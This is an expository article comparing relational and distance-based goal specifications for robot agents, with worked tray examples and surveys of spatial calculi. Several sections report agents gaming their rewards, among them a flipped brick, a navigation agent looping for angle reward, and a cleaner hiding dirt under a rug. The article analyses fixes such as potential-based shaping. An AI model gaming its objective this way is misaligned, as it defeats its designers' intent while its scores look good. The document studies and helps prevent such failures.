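# Specifying agent goals with qualitative spatial relations

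## Background: goals stated as relations and as distances

A robot that lays a table needs a goal specification, a formal statement of what it should achieve. Engineers write these in two main ways. They can give each object a target position and have the robot reduce the remaining distance, or they can list relations that must hold at the end, such as "the cup is inside the tray and apart from the jug", and leave the exact positions open. These are called qualitative spatial relations, and each one either holds or does not hold, whatever the exact coordinates. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built formal systems of such relations for many purposes. *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning* (Cohn and Renz, 2008) lists geographic databases, robot navigation, computer vision and the meaning of prepositions.

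The choice between relations and distances can matter because an agent that optimises a specification sometimes scores well on it without doing what its author wanted. A relation leaves out most of the measurements that a distance depends on. This may remove some loopholes, but it may also leave out something the author cared about.

### Agents, states and rewards

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, here mostly a robot arm, real or simulated, together with the program that moves it. A state is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, for instance the positions of the gripper, the cup and the jug. In reinforcement learning the agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that it receives after each action. What it learns is a policy π, a rule for choosing actions. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement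 Learning*, give the standard objective, which is to make the expected return as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward function, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The environment determines which states and actions are possible and how actions change the state, but a person has to supply R. For a simulated walking robot, designers typically add up terms that reward survival and forward movement and penalize effort.

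A designer who can specify the goal g directly has two simple choices of reward. The first is 1 when the state achieves g and 0 otherwise. The second is −d(s, g), the negative of a distance between the current state s and the goal, which rises towards 0 as the agent gets closer. A distance term is any part of a reward or cost that varies continuously with a measured distance or angle.

Distance terms are popular because an agent that begins by moving more or less at random may never reach the goal, in which case it learns nothing from a true-or-false reward. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a signal at the end of a task does not indicate whether a given action advanced the task or undid earlier progress.

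True-or-false goals are built from predicates, which are tests on the state that are either true or false, such as On(cup, tray). *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of simulated household activities, states its goals as logical expressions over predicates such as onTop(apple, table), and an activity succeeds when the whole expression is true. A success checker is the program that evaluates the predicates and declares a task done. Predicates can also be used to reward a learning agent. *Do It for HER* (2026) uses the term "logic reward specification" for schemes in which the reward at each step depends on whether a formula holds.

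Computing each predicate from geometry still requires measurements. In *Fail2Progress* (2025), a study of robots that learn from their failures, Inside(A, B) holds if the bounding box of A lies within the bounding box of B. Another relation, for an object on the boundary of a shelf or table, holds if the object is above the surface and less than 10 cm from the nearest edge, provided that the surface measures more than 20 cm. Unlike a distance term, a relational goal does not reward moving an object further once it has crossed the threshold.

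Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, offer a useful way to compare such different-looking statements. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards acquire meaning through the preferences they express, and two reward functions that rank behaviour identically express the same goal, however different their numbers. To compare a distance with a relation, then, one should look at which outcomes each places above which. (The correspondence between rewards and goals has limits. Abel and Ho restate a proof that some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable are beyond any reward that depends only on the most recent state.)

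### From intervals of time to regions of space

A relation calculus is a fixed set of relations with rules for deriving new relations from given ones. *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla, Lee and colleagues, 2016) uses points on a line as its simplest case. Exactly one of <, = and > holds between any two points, and from x < y and y < z we can infer x < z without knowing the points' coordinates.

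The best-known calculus for time describes relations between events that last. Allen (1983), in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*, observed that much of what people know about time is relative. For example, they may know that they found a letter while John was away, but not the date. Allen distinguished thirteen relations between two intervals, among them before, meets, overlaps and during, and gave a table for combining them. If interval i falls during j, and j is before k, then i is before k. Allen also noted that if each event is instead given a range of possible dates, no pair of ranges can express only that two events did not happen at the same time.

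Allen's relations can be applied to space by treating each axis separately. This works for rectangles that line up with the axes but can mislead in other cases. Cohn and Renz draw a small region that lies outside a larger one, even though its extent along each axis is contained in the larger region's extent. In 1992 Randell, Cui and Cohn published a logic that works on the regions themselves, later known as the Region Connection Calculus. Its only basic notion is connection. Galton's *Towards an integrated logic of space, time, and motion* describes two regions as connected if they overlap or touch. The calculus defines its other relations in terms of connection. For example, region x is part of region y if every region that connects to x also connects to y.

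RCC-8, the version with eight relations, matters most here. Two regions can be apart (DC, "disconnected"), touch without overlapping (EC, "externally connected"), partly overlap (PO) or be equal (EQ). The first can lie inside the second and touch its boundary (TPP, "tangential proper part") or lie inside without touching it (NTPP, "non-tangential proper part"). The inverses, TPPi and NTPPi, apply when the second region lies inside the first. These eight are base relations, meaning that exactly one of them holds between any two regions. Someone who knows only that the cup does not overlap the jug can write the set {DC, EC}. Other calculi describe direction, order or distance instead.

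Composition derives the possible relations between A and C from those between A and B and between B and C. If the cup is NTPP of the tray and the tray is DC from a lamp, the cup must be DC from the lamp. A constraint network is a set of objects with the permitted relations specified between each pair. Dylla and colleagues call an assignment of positions that satisfies every relation a solution, and note that a network typically has infinitely many. Stating a goal this way is attractive because any of these solutions achieves it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the same freedom to generate test scenes for *GeoMind*, a benchmark for robot arms. Objects in a line keep their left-to-right order while their positions and spacing vary, so an instruction about the second object from the left follows the same rule in every scene.

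### A cup, a jug and a tray

A small example makes the comparison exact. Seen from above, a square tray covers x and y from 0 to 30 cm. A cup with a round footprint of radius 4 cm has its target at (8, 15), and a jug of radius 5 cm has its target at (21, 15). As a sum of negative distances the goal reads

R = −( distance from cup to (8, 15) + distance from jug to (21, 15) )

and as relations between footprints it reads

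NTPP(cup, tray) and NTPP(jug, tray) and DC(cup, jug).

In coordinates, the relations require the cup's centre to be more than 4 cm from every edge of the tray, the jug's centre to be more than 5 cm from every edge, and the two centres to be more than 9 cm apart.

The goal set of a specification is the set of states it accepts. The distance sum does not define this set on its own. Only one arrangement scores the maximum of 0, and no robot will reach it exactly, so the designer must add a tolerance to determine which states are accepted. With a tolerance of 2 cm around the target, the accepted positions of the cup's centre form a disc with an area of π × 2², or about 12.6 square cm.

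If the jug stays on its target and the goal is defined by the relations, the tray's edges allow the cup's centre a square of 22 by 22 cm, or 484 square cm. The jug rules out a disc of radius 9 cm around (21, 15), of which about 212 square cm fall within that square. About 272 square cm remain, more than twenty times the area allowed by the 2 cm tolerance. Every arrangement with both objects less than 2 cm from their targets also satisfies all three relations.

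The two specifications differ in size and, more importantly, in how they rank outcomes. A few positions of the cup show the difference in ranking, with the jug on its target in each case.

| Cup centre | Situation | Distance reward | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 15) | cup on its target | 0 | all hold |
| (12, 15) | cup touches the jug | −4 | DC fails |
| (3, 15) | cup overhangs the edge by 1 cm | −5 | NTPP fails |
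| (8, 24) | cup inside the tray, clear of the jug | −9 | all hold |
| (24, 25) | cup inside the tray, on the far side of the jug | −18.9 | all hold |

The distance sum scores a cup that hangs over the edge as better than one that stands safely 9 cm from its target. Widening the tolerance does not fix this, because the target leaves the cup only 4 cm to spare on the sides facing the edge and the jug. A tolerance disc can therefore have a radius of at most 4 cm, or an area of about 50 square cm, before it includes overhanging cups and collisions. Allen's remark about date ranges applies here too. A tolerance gives each object a separate zone, and no pair of separate zones captures everything that "apart" allows, because the positions open to the cup depend on where the jug is.

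But the relations leave open some things that the targets fix. Swapping the cup and the jug preserves all three relations but lowers the distance sum to −26. Even with the jug in place, about 25 of the 272 square cm put the cup's centre to the right of the jug's. If the author wanted the cup on the left, the relational goal needs an additional relation of direction. Neither version specifies height, so a gripper that holds the cup in the air above (8, 15) satisfies both.

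### Exploitation as something to count

Whether any of these differences is a fault depends on what the goal's author wanted. A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a state the author would reject, and a false rejection when it fails a state the author would accept. If the author of the tray goal only wanted the cup and jug to be inside the tray and apart, the 2 cm tolerance falsely rejects about 259 square cm of good positions for the cup. If the author wanted a place setting correct to 2 cm, the relations falsely accept those same positions.

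*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the two errors named in its title, in which a robot benchmark's checker accepts a failed attempt or rejects a successful one. A verdict counts as wrong if a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene at the moment of the verdict disagrees with it. One checker accepted an attempt while the gripper still held the mouse 21 cm above its stand, because the checker tested only horizontal distance and the command to open the gripper. Another rejected an attempt in which the robot had picked up two bottles as instructed, because the checker also required the bottles to be at the centre of the table.

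False acceptance is a property of a checker at a particular state, and it may cause no harm for years. Exploitation, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, occurs when an agent's search leads it to score well on a specification without doing what the specification's author wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of a brick's bottom face and flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. The paper attributes such failures partly to specifications that are too broad because they omit a criterion. This risk is particularly relevant to relational goals, because their goal sets are broad by design.

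*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal criterion for comparing the proxy, the reward that the agent optimises, with the true reward that its designer has in mind. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. In the tray example, the relational and distance forms each fail this test for some true reward. If the true reward is 1 for objects inside the tray and apart, and 0 otherwise, a policy that leaves the cup at (3, 15) scores higher on the distance sum than one that leaves it at (8, 24), −5 against −9, but lower on the true reward. If the true reward instead measures closeness to the targets, moving the cup from (12, 15), where it touches the jug, to (24, 25) raises the relational score from 0 to 1 but takes the cup 15 cm further from its target.

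Neither form is safe for every author, so a claim that one is "more robust to exploitation" has to be about a particular task. Such a claim can be measured. One author writes the goal for that task twice, once in relations and once in distances. The same optimiser trains on each version with the same budget, and a person judges the outcomes from the same starting states. The relational goal is more robust if it produces fewer outcomes that score well but are unwanted.

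Unwanted outcomes that score well are easy to miscount. A distance sum needs a cut-off for what counts as scoring well, and a lenient cut-off will make it look worse. Wanted outcomes must be counted too, because an agent that learns nothing exploits nothing. If, over 100 runs, one goal passes 90 outcomes, 9 of them unwanted, and another passes 10, 2 of them unwanted, the second produces less exploitation in total, but a larger share of what it passes is unwanted. The count also depends on the strength of the optimiser, since Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss.

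The usual contrast also mixes two distinctions, because distance rewards tend to be graded and relational ones true-or-false. Either kind of goal can have either kind of reward. Farama's *Pick And Place*, a simulated task in which an arm moves a block to a target point, offers both for the same point. One reward is the negative distance between the block and the target, and the other has two values, depending on whether the block is within 5 cm of the target. A relation can likewise have a margin score, a number that measures by how much it holds or fails. For DC(cup, jug), this could be the distance between the centres minus 9 cm. An experiment that compares a graded distance with a true-or-false relation therefore changes two things at once, and either could cause a difference in exploitation.

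## How agents exploit distance rewards

The standard example of an exploited reward is a robot arm that flipped a brick instead of stacking it. The reward was based on the brick's height, and the mistake was in what it measured. A true-or-false test can have the same flaw, so the example is not a warning about distances in particular.

### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They rewarded the finished stack and also several stages on the way to it. Researchers call such extra reward shaping, because it makes a goal easier to learn. In the published version, the reward for grasping is

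r = 0.25 if the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 0 otherwise.

Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But the measured height depends on which point of the brick the program uses. While they were designing the reward, the program used "the wrong reference point", which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. This face is level with the table when the brick stands normally. The arm tipped the brick over, which takes much less skill than grasping it. The bottom face then pointed upwards, a brick's height above the table, so the arm received the grasping reward without holding the brick.

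Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for height, which suggests that the reward increased with height, but the published component has a threshold. The faulty version may have used either design. The difference matters little to the exploit, because flipping the brick raises its bottom face in both cases.

To rule out the flip, Krakovna and colleagues would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both requirements are relations, which gives some support to the idea that a relational goal would have helped. If a designer had written On(red, blue) and computed it from contact between the bricks, a flipped brick on the table would not have satisfied it. But a reward based on the distance between the correct faces would also have given that brick a low score, and On(red, blue) could still accept a red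 brick that rests upside down on the blue one.

Popov and colleagues found another failure, unrelated to measurement. The arm held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. The published reward gives 1 for a completed stack and 0.25 for a grasp, so stacking yields more in the end, but the learner must first go through some steps that yield less. This can happen whenever a designer rewards stages separately, whether the stages are defined by distances or relations.

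### Turning towards the goal, again and again

A reward can measure the right quantity and still go wrong in how it credits changes. Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022), in *Zero Experience Required*, trained agents to find the place in a building where someone had taken a given photograph. An agent that earned reward only for getting closer might look for an oven and stop beside it while facing a book on the counter. They therefore added a term for turning towards the view in the photograph:

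rₜ = (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + [dₜ ≤ 1 m] × (αₜ₋₁ − αₜ) − 0.01

Here dₜ is the distance to the goal position at step t, and αₜ is the angle in radians between the agent's view and the photograph's. The square bracket equals 1 within a metre of the goal and 0 elsewhere. The agent earns 5 for stopping within a metre of the goal, and another 5 if its view is also within 25° of the photograph's.

*OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) reports that its agent learned never to stop. The agent entered the radius around the goal, turned to face the right way, left the radius, turned back and repeated the sequence. It moves 0.25 m or turns 30° at a time, so we can calculate the reward for one loop. Suppose the goal photograph was taken facing east, and the agent stands 1.1 m east of the goal position, facing west.

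| Moves | Distance from goal afterwards | Distance term | Angle term | Step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step west, into the radius | 0.85 m | +0.25 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Six turns, until it faces east | 0.85 m | 0 | +3.14 | −0.06 |
| One step east, out of the radius | 1.10 m | −0.25 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Six turns, until it faces west | 1.10 m | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |

After 14 moves, the agent is back where it started, facing the same way, and has gained 3.00 in reward. Four of these loops are worth more than the 10 it would get for completing the task perfectly. The 1,000-step limit allows 71 loops, worth about 213 if later rewards are not discounted.

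This gain comes from the bracketed term, which does not penalize the agent for turning away from the goal view outside the radius. The ordinary distance term adds nothing, because the agent loses on the way out the reward it gained on the way in.

The exploit appeared after about 300 million training steps, when the agent's reward rose steeply while its success rate in unfamiliar buildings fell. Yadav and colleagues compared this reward with a corrected one, using the same large pretrained network. The corrected reward raised success from 76.5% to 82.0%, and raised a score that also accounts for path length from 44.1 to 58.7. These figures come from the version of each agent that did best during training, so they understate how far the exploiting agent eventually declined. With a smaller network and no pretraining, the original reward did not reduce success (60.6%, against 59.9% with the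 corrected reward), although paths were less efficient. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the exploit because they had not trained at a large enough scale.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a much older example of the same pattern from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The pattern also occurs without distance rewards. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing agent that earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course and went round in circles hitting the same ones. Relational rewards can fail this way too. If a robot gains 1 whenever the cup enters the tray and loses nothing when the cup leaves, its best policy may be to keep moving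 the cup in and out.

### Shaping that cancels around a loop

Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the remedy with an agent that moves along a row of positions towards a goal and loses 1 for every step. If the designer adds 3 for each step forwards, the agent gains 2 for a step forwards and loses 1 for a step back, so it can gain 1 from every round trip. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the agent loses 2 on every round trip, as it did under the original rewards.

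Ng, Harada and Russell gave the general rule in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ discounts later rewards, as in the expected return. Their theorem states that the policies that are optimal with this extra term are exactly those that are optimal without it, however the environment responds to the agent's actions. A natural potential for a robot is the negative of its distance from the goal.

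The proof rests on a cancellation, which Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set out. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁). The potential of every later state on the way cancels in the same manner, and after T steps only two terms remain:

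γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then the γᵀ term goes to zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The angle term cannot be potential-based. With γ = 1, a potential-based term must add up to Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0 around a loop, because the loop ends in the state where it began, but the angle term adds up to 3.14. The angle term is not potential-based with discounting either. An agent that loops forever collects a positive total from it, while an agent that starts in the same state but only turns on the spot outside the radius collects 0. A potential-based term would have given both agents −Φ(s₀). Jenner and colleagues also prove a converse for environments where the agent's actions can determine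 which of the possible next states follows. An added term that leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every such environment, whatever the task's own reward, must be potential-based.

Yadav and colleagues fixed the reward by treating the angle as π, or 180°, everywhere outside the radius. Turning towards the goal view still earns 3.14, but stepping out of the radius now loses 3.14, so the loop in the table has a net loss of 0.14 from its step penalties.

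Their correction subtracts one angle from the next without the factor γ, so it matches the theorem exactly only when γ = 1. Leaving out γ is equivalent to adding (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which favours staying in states with a high potential. With γ = 0.99, for example, the gains from turning come slightly before the loss from leaving, so they count for slightly more. By my arithmetic, the loop would earn about 0.12 from the angle and distance terms together, nearly offsetting step penalties of about 0.13.

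The classical guarantee has two other conditions that are easy to overlook. When an episode stops after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent ends up, so the designer should set the potential to 0 in states that end the task. The potential must also stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current systems revise their guidance as the agent learns, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

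### Errors that offset each other

The theorem covers distances that guide an agent towards a goal defined by another reward. In the tray example from the previous section, the distances themselves define the goal, and they have a different weakness. The tray is 30 cm wide, the cup's target is at (8, 15), and the jug, which has a radius of 5 cm, has its target at (21, 15).

| Cup | Jug | Distance sum | Relations |
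|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm right of target | 3 cm right of target | −6 | all hold |
| on target | 5 cm right of target | −5 | NTPP(jug, tray) fails |

When both objects are 3 cm too far right, the jug's edge is at 29 cm and both objects are on the tray. When the cup is exactly in place and the jug is 5 cm too far right, the jug's edge is at 31 cm and overhangs the tray by 1 cm. The second arrangement scores better on the distance sum, because its errors total 5 cm instead of 6 cm. Only the first arrangement satisfies the relations.

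Giving the objects different weights does not solve the problem. For the safe arrangement to score higher, an error in the jug's position must count more than 1.5 times as much as the same error in the cup's. In the mirror-image case, both objects are still on the tray if they are 3 cm too far left, but if the jug is exact and the cup is 5 cm too far left, the cup overhangs by 1 cm. To rank these two arrangements correctly, the cup's errors must count more than 1.5 times as much as the jug's, so no pair of weights works for both cases.

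Squaring the distances works better here, since 3² + 3² = 18 is less than 5² = 25. But moving both objects 5 cm up the tray, where there is plenty of room, gives 50, which is worse than the overhanging jug's 25. Distance from a target doesn't depend on where the edge is, so no way of combining the two distances can account for the edge.

A conjunction of relations doesn't allow this compensation, because the goal stays false while the jug overhangs, whatever the robot does with the cup. This advantage depends on keeping the relations separate. If a designer adds up their margin scores, the two arrangements in the table tie at 12.

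How much harm compensation does depends on whether the agent can achieve the best arrangement. An agent that can put both objects exactly on target will score 0 and satisfy its author. The ranking of imperfect arrangements matters when an obstacle, a time limit or an imprecise gripper prevents this.

### Dirt under the rug

One experiment used both a distance term and a true-or-false measure, and the agent exploited the true-or-false measure. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. A simulated cleaner has 40 steps to move, vacuum up dirt, empty it into the bin or cover dirt with a rug. It can carry only one load at a time.

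The proxy reward counts cells that are empty or covered, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Covering a patch of dirt raises the proxy by 1 in a single action. Vacuuming it also raises the proxy by 1, but carrying the dirt to the bin adds nothing more. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged a proxy score of 24.0 and a true score of 0, while the one that delivered it averaged 23.9 and 3.6.

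Osei then trained an agent using a reward based on changes in the proxy and a potential-based term for its distance from the next patch of dirt or the bin. After 500 episodes on one fixed layout, its final policy had a proxy score of 23, covered two patches and delivered no dirt. Another agent also received a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. After 800 episodes, it also had a proxy score of 23, but it covered no patches and delivered two loads.

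The penalized agent also trained for longer, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the experiment does not isolate the penalty's effect. The totals also contain small discrepancies. The grid starts with a proxy score of 20, and Osei reports a gain of 2 for the unpenalized agent, which would make 22, not 23. The penalized agent incurred one penalty without covering anything, which implies that it finished with an undelivered load, although according to the text it abandoned none.

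Both agents had the distance term, but on this layout it gave neither an incentive to hide dirt. The exploited quantity was a count of cells that pass a test, much like a count of satisfied predicates. Replacing the distance term with more relations would not have helped unless one of those relations distinguished dirt in the bin from dirt under a rug.

### What distance terms do well

Popov and colleagues added rewards one at a time to test how much an agent needs feedback before its first success. Agents rewarded only for a finished stack made no progress on the full task. Adding a reward for grasping taught them to grasp, but slowly. Adding another for reaching the brick sped this up, but they still got no further than grasping. They learned to stack only after the researchers added two smoothly varying terms, one for the distance from the gripper to the brick and one for the distance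 from the brick to its place on the stack. Agents could also learn from the plain reward, without the distance terms, when they began some episodes partway through a successful attempt.

Graded feedback also works on real robots. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate task progress from camera images, and used changes in that estimate as potential-based shaping. After the model had seen one demonstration of a new task, a robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour. The estimate is a learned measure of progress, not a geometric distance, so this result supports distance terms only indirectly. The model can also wrongly give high scores to unfamiliar scenes. To guard against this, Tan and colleagues compare an estimate made from the starting state with one made from the goal, and largely ignore the new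 estimate when the two disagree.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of even a correctly shaped reward depends on the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is, and that adding a constant to the potential function can speed up learning.

Precision is a separate reason to use distances. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), a real arm learned to press one Lego block onto another in less than two hours. Its reward included the negative logarithm of the distance, to encourage accuracy when the block was nearly in place. With this term, each millimetre of progress increases the reward more as the block gets closer. Going from 2 mm to 1 mm adds about 0.7, compared with about 0.1 for going from 10 mm to 9 mm. Another policy, which learned without this term to approach the block while avoiding an obstacle, brought the blocks close together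 but never stacked them. The two policies had different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the idea that being near the target is not enough for a tight fit.

A designer can combine relations and distances by defining the goal with relations and using distance only as a shaping potential. On the tray, the robot would earn 1 at each step while all three relations hold, plus a shaping reward based on the sum of the distances. If the task has no end, the shaping adds the same total to every policy, so a well-placed cup can no longer make up for an overhanging jug. For the same reason, the shaping cannot express a lasting preference for a cup that is 1 cm from its target over one that is 5 cm away. A designer who wants that precision has to include it in the goal, either as a distance or as a tighter relation.

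## Choosing the relations: what each calculus can and cannot say

RCC-8 is enough for the tray goal, but specifying that the cup should stand to the left of the jug requires a different calculus. Dylla and colleagues list about forty families of calculi, which differ in the objects they describe and the aspects of space they cover. The choice of calculus determines which unwanted states a goal can exclude.

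### What makes a set of relations a calculus

The base relations of a calculus must cover every case without overlapping. Dylla and colleagues illustrate why with points on a line. If the only relations are < and >, two points in the same place stand in no relation, and a reasoning program would report a contradiction in a possible scene. If the relations are ≤ and ≥, two equal points satisfy both, so the same fact has two descriptions.

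When both conditions hold, a state fails a goal such as {DC, EC} exactly when its regions stand in one of the other six RCC-8 relations. The eight relations form 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. Every state satisfies the full set, and no state satisfies the empty set.

A calculus also has an inverse operation, which converts the cup's relation to the tray into the tray's relation to the cup, and a composition rule, which helps detect contradictory goals.

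### Contact, order, direction and movement

RCC-8 describes only contact and overlap. Rost, Hotz and von Riegen, in *Supporting Mobile Robot's Tasks through Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, used it for a robot waiter in a fictional restaurant. They wrote "the cup is on the table" as the set {PO, TPP, NTPP}. Including PO allows the cup to stick out over the edge, but PO covers every degree of overlap, from a sliver to nearly the whole cup. As a round cup slides across a straight edge, its centre is beyond the edge for half the distance over which PO holds, and an ordinary cup would fall there. Leaving PO out would reject a safe cup that overhangs by a millimetre, and RCC-8 has no relation that allows only small overhangs.

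The rectangle algebra represents each object by its axis-aligned bounding box and compares the boxes on each axis using Allen's thirteen relations. This gives 13² = 169 base relations. The block algebra does the same in three dimensions and has 13³ = 2,197. Its vertical axis can distinguish a cup that stands on a flat tray from one that a gripper holds above the tray. In both cases, the cup's interval is during the tray's on each horizontal axis. On the vertical axis, the tray's interval meets the standing cup's but is before the held cup's.

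This distinction depends on two heights being exactly equal. *Grounding Dynamic Spatial Relations for Embodied (Robot) Interaction* (2016) uses similar relations to describe scenes in front of a robot, but treats "meets" as irrelevant to visual perception because it holds only for an instant. A checker that relies on "meets" therefore needs a tolerance.

Boxes are also inaccurate for round or rotated objects. With the jug on its target, the cup and jug are apart across 272 square cm of cup positions, but their boxes overlap in about 40 of those. A goal that requires separate boxes would wrongly reject the positions where they overlap.

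Cardinal direction calculi use fixed compass directions, which on a tray can be any agreed pair of axes. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) describes a version for points with nine relations. N(x, y) holds if x lies exactly on the line running north from y, and NE(x, y) holds if x lies anywhere both north and east of y. The other directions work the same way, and the ninth relation holds if x and y are in the same place. To put the cup to the left of the jug, a goal would use {NW, W, SW}, because W alone allows only positions on a single line.

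Another version compares regions. It extends the sides of the reference object's bounding box to divide the plane into nine tiles, and each relation lists the tiles that the other object occupies, which gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 relations. Dylla and colleagues point out that these relations lack exact inverses. For example, if a narrow vase is N of a wide tray, the tray is not S of the vase, because it extends beyond the vase's S tile. Someone who treats the two statements as equivalent could write an impossible goal by accident.

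Compass directions also don't record which way an object points, so they cannot express that a chair faces a table. OPRA, the Oriented Point Algebra, represents each object as a point with a direction. Each relation gives the sector in which each point lies as seen from the other (Mossakowski and Moratz, 2010, *Qualitative Reasoning about Relative Direction on Adjustable Levels of Granularity*). A number m sets the resolution. With m = 2 there are eight sectors: four lines (front, left, back and right) and the four quarters between them. This gives 8 × 8 relations for points in different places and 8 more for points in the same place, or 72 in all. Two chairs face each other, at any distance, if each is on the other's front line.

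*Extending Binary Qualitative Direction Calculi with a Granular Distance Concept* (Moratz, 2010) adds distance by giving each point a reference length. The other point is close if the distance between them is smaller than this length, equal if it is the same, and distant if it is larger. The distance is compared with each point's reference length separately, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 relations. If a guest's reference length is their arm's reach, an author can require the salt to be close to the guest. The reference length in such a goal is a measured number, as a tolerance is.

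The Qualitative Trajectory Calculus (QTC) describes the relative movement of two points. As summarized in *QTC3D* (Mavridis, Bellotto and colleagues, 2014), a relation is a list of signs. For objects k and l, one sign is − if k is approaching l, + if k is moving away, and 0 if the distance is steady. Another sign describes l's movement in the same way. Further signs can compare speeds or show whether each object is moving to the left or right of the line between them. The simplest version has 9 relations, and *A Trajectory Calculus for Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Using Answer Set Programming* (2018) gives 81 for the version with left and right.

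Excluding the QTC pair (−, −) forbids a robot to approach a person who is approaching it. But QTC cannot specify where the robot should stop, because "approaching" applies equally at 10 m and at 10 cm. A reward for every approaching step would let the robot collect reward by going back and forth, as the navigation agent did. The signs for left and right work only in the plane, because a line does not divide three-dimensional space into two sides. Mavridis and colleagues replace them with the signs of three rotation angles, and for real data they count an angle as 0 if it is within a chosen threshold of 0.

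| Calculus | Base relations | A goal it states well | A goal it cannot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCC-8 | 8 | The cup is inside the tray and apart from the jug | The cup is to the left of the jug |
| Rectangle or block algebra | 169 or 2,197 | The box stands on the shelf, flush with its left end | The knife lies diagonally across the plate |
| Cardinal directions | 9 for points, 511 for regions | The vase is north-east of the lamp | The chair faces the table |
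| OPRA with m = 2 | 72 | The two chairs face each other | The chairs are less than 2 m apart |
| Qualitative distance | 9 | The salt is within the guest's reach | The salt is on the guest's right |
| QTC | 9 in the simplest version | The robot does not approach a person who is approaching it | The robot stops at the door |

Designers can combine calculi. Rost and colleagues used cardinal directions alongside RCC-8. The same pair would let the tray's author add that the cup is to the left of the jug. Rost and colleagues also wanted the robot to check whether an object was within reach, but neither calculus provides distances, so another program first had to convert measured positions into relations.

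### Rules for whole classes of objects

The goals so far concern particular objects. A rule for packing boxes, such as "all cans go east of all oranges", must also apply to cans and oranges that the author has never seen. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, designed a language for such rules called PARCC, short for positionally-augmented RCC. It uses two relations from the Region Connection Calculus, EC (touching) and DR ("discrete from"). DR means that the interiors of two objects do not overlap, so it covers both DC and EC. PARCC adds a compass direction to each relation and applies it to classes of objects:

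DR_N(A, B): every object in A lies wholly to the north of every object in B.

EC_N(A, B): every object in A has some object in B touching its north side.

The rule for contact requires only "some" object in B, which makes sense because a can is rarely able to touch every orange in a box. The direction in DR_N is the position of the object in A, but in the paper's examples of EC_N it is the side of that object where the contact occurs.

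Negation in PARCC is stronger than in ordinary logic. "Not DR_N(A, B)" means that no object in A lies north of everything in B, whereas in ordinary logic it would hold if even one object in A were not north of everything in B.

Authors join these statements with "and", "or" and "not". In one formula from the paper, G stands for the green objects and W for the walls of a box:

(EC_E(G, G) or EC_E(G, W)) and (EC_N(G, G) or EC_N(G, W) or EC_S(G, G) or EC_S(G, W))

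In words, every green object has a green object or a wall against its east side, and a green object or a wall against its north or south side. Each green object therefore sits in a corner formed by its neighbours.

This reading requires "or" to apply to each object separately, but the paper's formal definition applies it to the class as a whole. Under that definition, the part about the east side would require either every green object to have another green object to its east or every green object to have a wall there. The easternmost green object cannot have another to its east, so all of them would have to touch a wall. Cuellar and colleagues clearly intend "or" to apply to each object, since they explain the formulas that way and their program tests one object at a time, but an agent that followed the formal definition would pursue a different goal.

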